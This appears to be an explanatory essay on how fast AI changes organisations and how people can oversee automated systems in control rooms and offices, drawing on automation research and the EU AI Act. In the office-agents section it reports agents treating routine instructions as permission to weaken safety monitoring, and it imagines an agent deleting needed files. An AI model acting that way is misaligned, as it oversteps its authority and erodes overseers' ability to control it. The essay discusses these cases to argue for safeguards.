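Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. A record-breaking new model is therefore not evidence against their view. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They treat this delay as a starting point for asking how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

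These cases give their argument a lot of support. London's ambulance dispatch collapsed after a change in working arrangements rather than in software. The recovery took years because managers had to win back the staff's trust as well as write a better program. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

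But organisations can change quickly when they want to. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October, the figure was $2,400. OpenAI is about as favourable a case as possible, since it makes the product, employs enthusiasts and does not pay list prices. Still, a fourfold rise in roughly two months suggests that working habits do not always take years to change.

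The opposing forecast is that sufficiently capable AI will get around or remove such obstacles. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out a detailed version in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, AI companies automate programming and then AI research. The resulting systems are much more capable, and they build a robot economy in special zones with few of the usual regulations. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of view technological determinism, though few of its supporters would use that term.

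One good argument that AI could take on informal work is based on how people learn it. A new signaller learns by watching, asking questions, making mistakes and finding out whom to call, without a record of every glance and favour that colleagues have exchanged. An agent that could learn the same way would not need the complete record that earlier programs lacked. If one copy learned a control room's habits, every other copy could have them too.

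A newcomer needs permission to make mistakes and colleagues who are willing to help. An office can often provide both. An ambulance service can let an agent practise in a simulator, but the simulator will include only the informal habits its designers knew about. An agent could also observe the dispatchers for a year, as a human trainee might. No experiment described so far has tried this, so we can't rule it out.

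A second argument is that firms can rebuild the work so that nobody has to learn the old habits, as Amazon did with its shelves. A new company that used machines from the start could compete with an old one still trying to fit machines around its staff, and customers might switch to it even if no existing organisation changed. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, expresses doubt that even artificial general intelligence would produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy". But a firm could automate a great deal without becoming one.

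How much of a setting can be rebuilt seems to depend on who controls it. Amazon owns its warehouses, so it could change the shelves, the layout and the jobs together. A taxi company can't redesign city streets or choose what a fire crew does, and an air traffic service can't decide how a neighbouring country runs its airspace. Machines in these settings have to work with the way people already behave.

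Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. They may be right about the economy as a whole, but a forecaster looking at one workplace has less need to choose, because both views can be right in different places. A warehouse or a software company could automate rapidly while a nearby control room automates very slowly. No case from the 1980s or 1990s can settle the most important disagreement, which is whether AI that automates its own research would become capable enough to eliminate that difference in speed.

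### Questions to ask about a new setting

The cases suggest some questions that are often easier to answer than how intelligent the next model will be.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Does one organisation control the whole setting? | Amazon could redesign its warehouses, but Waymo has to share the street with fire crews |
| How long can a decision wait? | A complaint about parking can wait for several minutes, while an ambulance can't |
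| Do exceptions arrive one at a time or all at once? | Waymo's remote staff coped with ordinary requests until a power cut produced too many together |
| Do the records contain what staff use to decide? | London's computer had the wrong locations for ambulances that radio operators could have found |
| Can the organisation go back if the launch fails? | London's ambulance service recovered more easily in 2011, when it could restore the old system |
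| What does the buyer want from the machine? | A port may accept slower cranes if they cost less to run and injure fewer people |
| Who has to agree before the machine can act alone? | An aviation regulator can delay a system that would pass any test of average performance |

A forecaster should answer these questions before looking at benchmark scores, and write down a date for each of the three outcomes: AI can do the task in tests, it improves the performance of the whole system, and most organisations adopt it.

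Some results should lead forecasters to expect deployment sooner. One would be a shadow trial in which an agent's clearances were reliable during storms as well as on quiet days. Another would be software releases rising as fast as coding activity, which would suggest that the rest of the process was catching up. Models passing whole tasks in Epoch's tests would matter more than their average score rising from 65 to 75 percent. The clearest sign would be an agent that joined an experienced team doing fast, shared work and raised the team's output within weeks, without anyone's job being redesigned.

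Other results should push the forecast back. If more firms quietly rehired the people they had replaced, as Ford did, employers would probably be adopting AI faster than it was improving their work. The same would be true if staff reported spending more hours each week on coordination while output stayed flat. In a control room, the strongest evidence would be that a machine with the same information as the staff still did worse than they did on the busiest days, even after a long time in use.

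## How should people oversee AI in such settings?

Organisations that automate fast, shared work usually keep someone to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. To restore some of what automation loses, this supervisor needs knowledge the machine lacks and enough time and practice to use it, but automation often takes these away.

### The person who stays

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, which are likely to include the hardest cases.

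The operator also loses the practice those cases require. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

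Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act within seconds can't do this.

Bainbridge also cited experiments in which people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Balfe reviewed later research and found this concern less convincing for real control rooms. Most of the experiments used simple signals that meant little to the people watching, and a study with a simulated pasteurisation plant found no such decline in attention. Operators who check a reliable system less often may be using their time well.

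Bainbridge's point about checking decisions is harder to answer. If an employer installs a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and even that is difficult from the computer's own records. In London's ambulance control room in 1992, supervisors who saw only the screens would have seen the same wrong locations the computer was using.

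These problems may grow over time, because the first people to supervise an automatic system have usually done the work by hand and their successors have not. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

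### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared a person using AI with the person alone and the AI alone. The paper expresses each of the 370 measured effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

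People with AI did much better than people alone (average g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone.

| Type of experiment | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

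In more than 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment, people classified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent, so human judgement seems to have made the decisions less accurate than the AI's alone.

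This is a problem for human oversight, since employers often automate a decision precisely because the machine is better at it. But a machine that is better on average over a year can still do worse on the day of a disruption, so a supervisor who handled only the cases where people do better might improve results. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their small average gain could easily be due to chance.

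Newer evidence adds support for this idea. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Results tended to be better when the person and the AI divided the work, although these experiments may have differed in other ways too. The agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, since the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

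Both analyses are weaker evidence about control rooms than about tasks such as reading an X-ray. They measure how well people and AI complete a set task, but a dispatcher's most useful contribution may be calling a crew and learning something nobody had recorded.

### When the advice is wrong

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive care cases. For each case, they saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither. They then rated how concerned they were about the patient. Good performance meant more concern for patients who had emergencies and less for those who did not.

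Participants performed 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Some cases were easy for nurses alone but hard for the AI, and nurses consistently misjudged these after seeing a misleading prediction. The notes did little to help, even when they contradicted the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else.

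These figures describe the best and worst predictions, so the average effect depends on how often each occurs. If every prediction were one or the other, with gains of 60 percent and losses of 108 percent, nurses would break even when about 36 percent of predictions were misleading. A useful tool should mislead far less often than that. But a hospital could reasonably reject a tool even if it improved average performance, because a missed emergency may kill a patient, while an unnecessary check takes a few minutes.

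Specialists can also fail to benefit from a good tool. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues of hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did no better on average than those without. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also overlooked that they and the AI had often used the same information, so agreement between them was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

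Moehring says a slightly weaker AI could sometimes be a better partner if it learned from information the person does not already see. By the same reasoning, it may help to give a supervisor information the machine lacks, such as the crews' radio conversations.

Extra human knowledge does not always help, though. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied sales forecasts for 1,888 products that a large consumer goods company supplied to a Chinese online retailer. They randomly assigned each product to one of three methods for 50 weeks: the AI forecast sales alone, a team of 15 experienced forecasters could intervene at the main steps, or the team could intervene at every step.

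Human adjustment helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least with short-range forecasts when uncertainty was high. Revilla and colleagues attribute this pattern to people mistaking random changes in recent sales for a trend. The forecasters could get some informal knowledge by asking colleagues about promotions and deliveries, but it did not make up for this tendency.

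People may add more when they can find out what is happening than when they have to guess, which could reconcile this result with the idea that people are most useful when events are fast and uncertain. Uncertainty in the retail study meant things like a short sales history, which people couldn't resolve by asking someone, whereas a dispatcher who is unsure whether an ambulance is free can ask the crew. The study also focused on results from the final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic may have made buying patterns unusual.

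### How many exceptions can one person handle?

Even a skilled supervisor needs enough time. Suppose a system makes 300 decisions an hour. A person who had to approve every decision would have 12 seconds for each. If people review only the exceptions, and each takes 4 minutes, a 4 percent exception rate creates 12 exceptions an hour, or 48 minutes of work for one person. During a disruption, the rate might rise to 10 percent, creating 30 exceptions an hour, or 120 minutes of work, which would fully occupy two people.

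If exceptions arrive at random, the staff who handle them need spare time, because some exceptions will arrive in clusters. The earlier queue model for a single crane or clerk can be extended to several staff to estimate how long each exception would take, including the wait.

| Share of decisions that are exceptions | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 min | 4.8 min | 4.1 min |
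| 10% | Backlog keeps growing | Backlog keeps growing | 5.8 min |

On a normal day, one supervisor has 12 free minutes an hour, yet the average exception takes 20 minutes to resolve. A second supervisor cuts this to under 5 minutes, but each would be busy for only 24 minutes an hour. A manager looking for savings might remove one of them, which would leave the service with one person when it needed three. Disruption may also make each exception take longer to resolve. Signallers in the simulator reported a sharp rise in workload when a platform closed.

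Reviewers of AI-written code have faced a slower version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, proposed code changes had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, AI tools came to review 84 percent of changes. About half of all changes still received a human approval without comment. The typical reviewer was giving about twice as many of these approvals as before, though such an approval can come from a careful reader who found nothing wrong.

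The company's records showed no sudden loss of quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be merged. Perhaps much of the old human review had been unnecessary, or the automatic reviewers were good enough. But the share of changes undone is a crude measure of quality that can miss security flaws and hard-to-maintain code. Code can also usually wait for a reviewer, unlike an emergency call.

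Better AI may make people check less carefully. Suppose each check takes 2 minutes. If one decision in 10 is wrong, a reviewer finds a mistake about every 20 minutes. If one in 200 is wrong, they find about one per working day. Gérard Cachon, an economist interviewed by Wharton Human AI Research, argues that motivating careful checking therefore becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

### Design rules and their costs

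For *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2012), Balfe, Wilson and colleagues interviewed 10 users of Britain's automatic route setting. *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?* (Golightly and Dadashi) lists the ten principles that resulted. Some require a machine that works consistently, correctly and under varied conditions. The others require a system that people can see into, understand, direct and use to plan ahead, and that leaves them responsible for the outcome and protects their skills. Ten interviews are a narrow basis, but evidence from other settings supports much of the advice and suggests some additions.

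People should be able to see what the machine is set to do next. Automatic route setting gave signallers little feedback, but with more warning they could prevent a bad route instead of undoing it. Showing the next action is different from explaining a recommendation, and the evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no clear difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one people gained more from AI that provided them. Letting people see the machine's next action may reduce efficiency because, as Bainbridge pointed out, a computer whose decisions people must follow in detail has to use methods, and work at a speed, that people can follow.

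Staff also need to be able to redirect the automation without switching it off. Golightly and Dadashi report that signallers who can't understand or correct automation in time may turn it off, which is especially serious if the timetable was planned around its use. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators on the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. Golightly and Dadashi recommend letting controllers change the goals and limits of a new plan repeatedly as a disruption develops. However, adding controls creates more combinations to test, and staff could use the controls for their own convenience.

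The system should rank exceptions by urgency and group those with the same cause. In London in 1992, urgent messages disappeared off the screen among less important ones. Bainbridge warned that large numbers of flashing red lights confuse operators, and recommended software to analyse alarms. A wrong ranking can hide the most urgent case, so staff should be able to see the whole list, and the system should move a case up if it has waited too long.

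Colleagues whose decisions affect one another within seconds should work within sight and hearing of each other. The studies of London Underground control rooms provide the best evidence for this, though they did not measure its effect on delays. Working this way takes up space, creates noise and forgoes the savings an employer could make by moving staff to separate or remote offices. A good shared display can replace some of this contact. Golightly and Dadashi describe railway disruptions in which staff in different organisations coordinate by telephone, so each may know only part of the plan. Putting them in one room is seldom practical, so a shared plan may help them more.

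Introducing automation in stages lets staff discover problems while they can still correct them. London's ambulance service did this successfully in 1996, although it also made other changes. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro similarly recommends that offices start with a basic workflow and refine it as results come in. A staged introduction takes longer and may mean paying for two systems at once. People and machines can also end up following different instructions, as happened at Überlingen, so each stage needs clear rules about who decides.

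Staff need regular practice with the manual fallback, including at realistic volumes. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Ten minutes in an eight-hour shift is only 2 percent of working time, but performance may fall during those minutes. A simulator avoids that risk but can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised teaching general problem-solving strategies. Practice has limits, since London's paper backup worked on an ordinary morning in 2017 but not on New Year's Day.

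Finally, employers should measure how well people and AI perform together. In Copenhagen, the machine recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but its alerts brought no clear improvement. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results for each group separately. They acknowledge that such tests are slow and expensive, and they have an interest in promoting a method they developed. Even so, a failure does less harm in a test than after launch. In a control room, the test should include several staff at once and a realistic rush, because a study of one nurse with one patient can't show how delays spread.

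### Agents in the office

AI agents in offices need the same kind of supervision, although most of their work is less urgent. Office instructions often depend on common ground. Suppose a manager asks for the old project files to be cleared out by Friday. A colleague might know that the lawyers still need some of them, or ask what "old" means. An agent with permission to delete files could follow the wording exactly and destroy something important.

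In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. More precise instructions can prevent some of these mistakes, but nobody can list every exception in advance. Limiting what an agent may do without asking is more practical. The agent could list the files it plans to delete, move them to an archive and wait for approval before removing them permanently. The manager could take one folder off the list without cancelling the whole job.

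If an agent asked for approval before every action, people would lose much of the time it was meant to save. For an agent that takes 200 actions a day, at one minute per request, approvals would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If it asked only about the 5 percent of actions that are hard to undo, they would take 10 minutes. But this relies on the agent to recognise which actions those are. For the most serious ones, such as changing its own monitoring or sending a large payment, the employer should use access controls that do not depend on the agent's judgement.

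When colleagues share an agent, two managers may give it conflicting instructions, each assuming that the other knows about theirs. A person would probably mention the conflict over lunch, but an agent needs an explicit way to raise it with both managers. The team also needs to decide whose instruction takes priority.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made some of these practices a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

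The same article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting of use. A stricter rule applies to identifying people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

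These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include dispatching emergency services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into certain regulated products.

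Article 14 matches several of the design rules, particularly those on understanding and overriding the machine. But it does not specifically cover how many exceptions a supervisor can handle or whether colleagues can hear one another. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on AI providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The nurse study gives this argument some support, since telling nurses that people can rely too much on AI may do little if a red bar still dominates the screen.

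A stop button is also less useful where the work can't wait. An office agent can stop halfway through a report, but if an ambulance service stops its dispatch system, people keep ringing for help. Stopping it safely requires a fallback that can handle the calls.

### Oversight as a formality

Human oversight can reassure the public without giving anyone real control. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see oversight as a panacea and assume they can stop worrying about AI once somebody is checking it. An employer may also want a person in charge so that it can blame that person when the machine fails.

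An employer who adopts only the principle that operators should remain responsible for overall performance makes this danger worse. Responsibility is fair only if the operator has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. In the staffing example, a lone supervisor during a disruption can resolve 15 of the 30 exceptions that arrive each hour. Punishing the supervisor for a mistake in one of the other 15 would do nothing to prevent the next mistake. The manager who decided on the staffing had more control over the outcome.

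Records of overrides can help show whether oversight is only a formality, but they are easy to misread. A supervisor who changes nothing all year may be ignoring the decisions, or the machine may have made no mistakes worth correcting. An employer could plant a few known errors to find out which. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. Planting the errors in a simulator or in a separate sample of past cases would avoid that problem.

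### The case for removing the supervisor

If people often worsen the decisions of an AI that outperforms them, an employer may do better to automate the decision fully and spend the supervisor's wages on a stronger fallback. Moehring suggests partial automation, in which the AI makes the decisions for which its confidence is high and people concentrate on the rest.

Suppose an AI is confident in 80 percent of cases and gets 99 percent of those right, but only 79 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95 percent. If a person takes over the uncertain cases and gets 85 percent of them right, overall accuracy rises to 96.2 percent, and nobody has to check the other 80 percent. However, this works only if the AI's confidence is reliable. An AI that is confident but wrong in unusual conditions will not hand those cases to a person.

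Some decisions also have to be made faster than a person can make them. Bainbridge argued that failures lasting only a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant without one if failure would be unacceptable. When shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do that automatically too. A warehouse robot can stop and wait, but an aircraft in flight can't, so engineers have to provide another way to keep it under control.

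The fallback can provide less than the normal service. Railways can run fewer trains, and Britain's air traffic service restricted flights when its software failed in 2023. Full automation is therefore more attractive where an organisation can reduce demand quickly, because a smaller staff can run what is left. Those staff still need practice, and full automation gives them even less of it than supervision does. A second, independent machine could take over instead of staff, as long as the same bad data can't stop both machines, as it did in the air traffic failure.

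Ambulance services have fewer options because they can't postpone emergencies. Until a machine can handle the busiest night, including its own failures, they need enough trained dispatchers to run the service without it. It makes sense to give those dispatchers a real part in the work on ordinary days, even if the machine could do that part slightly better, because they need the practice to stay able to take over.
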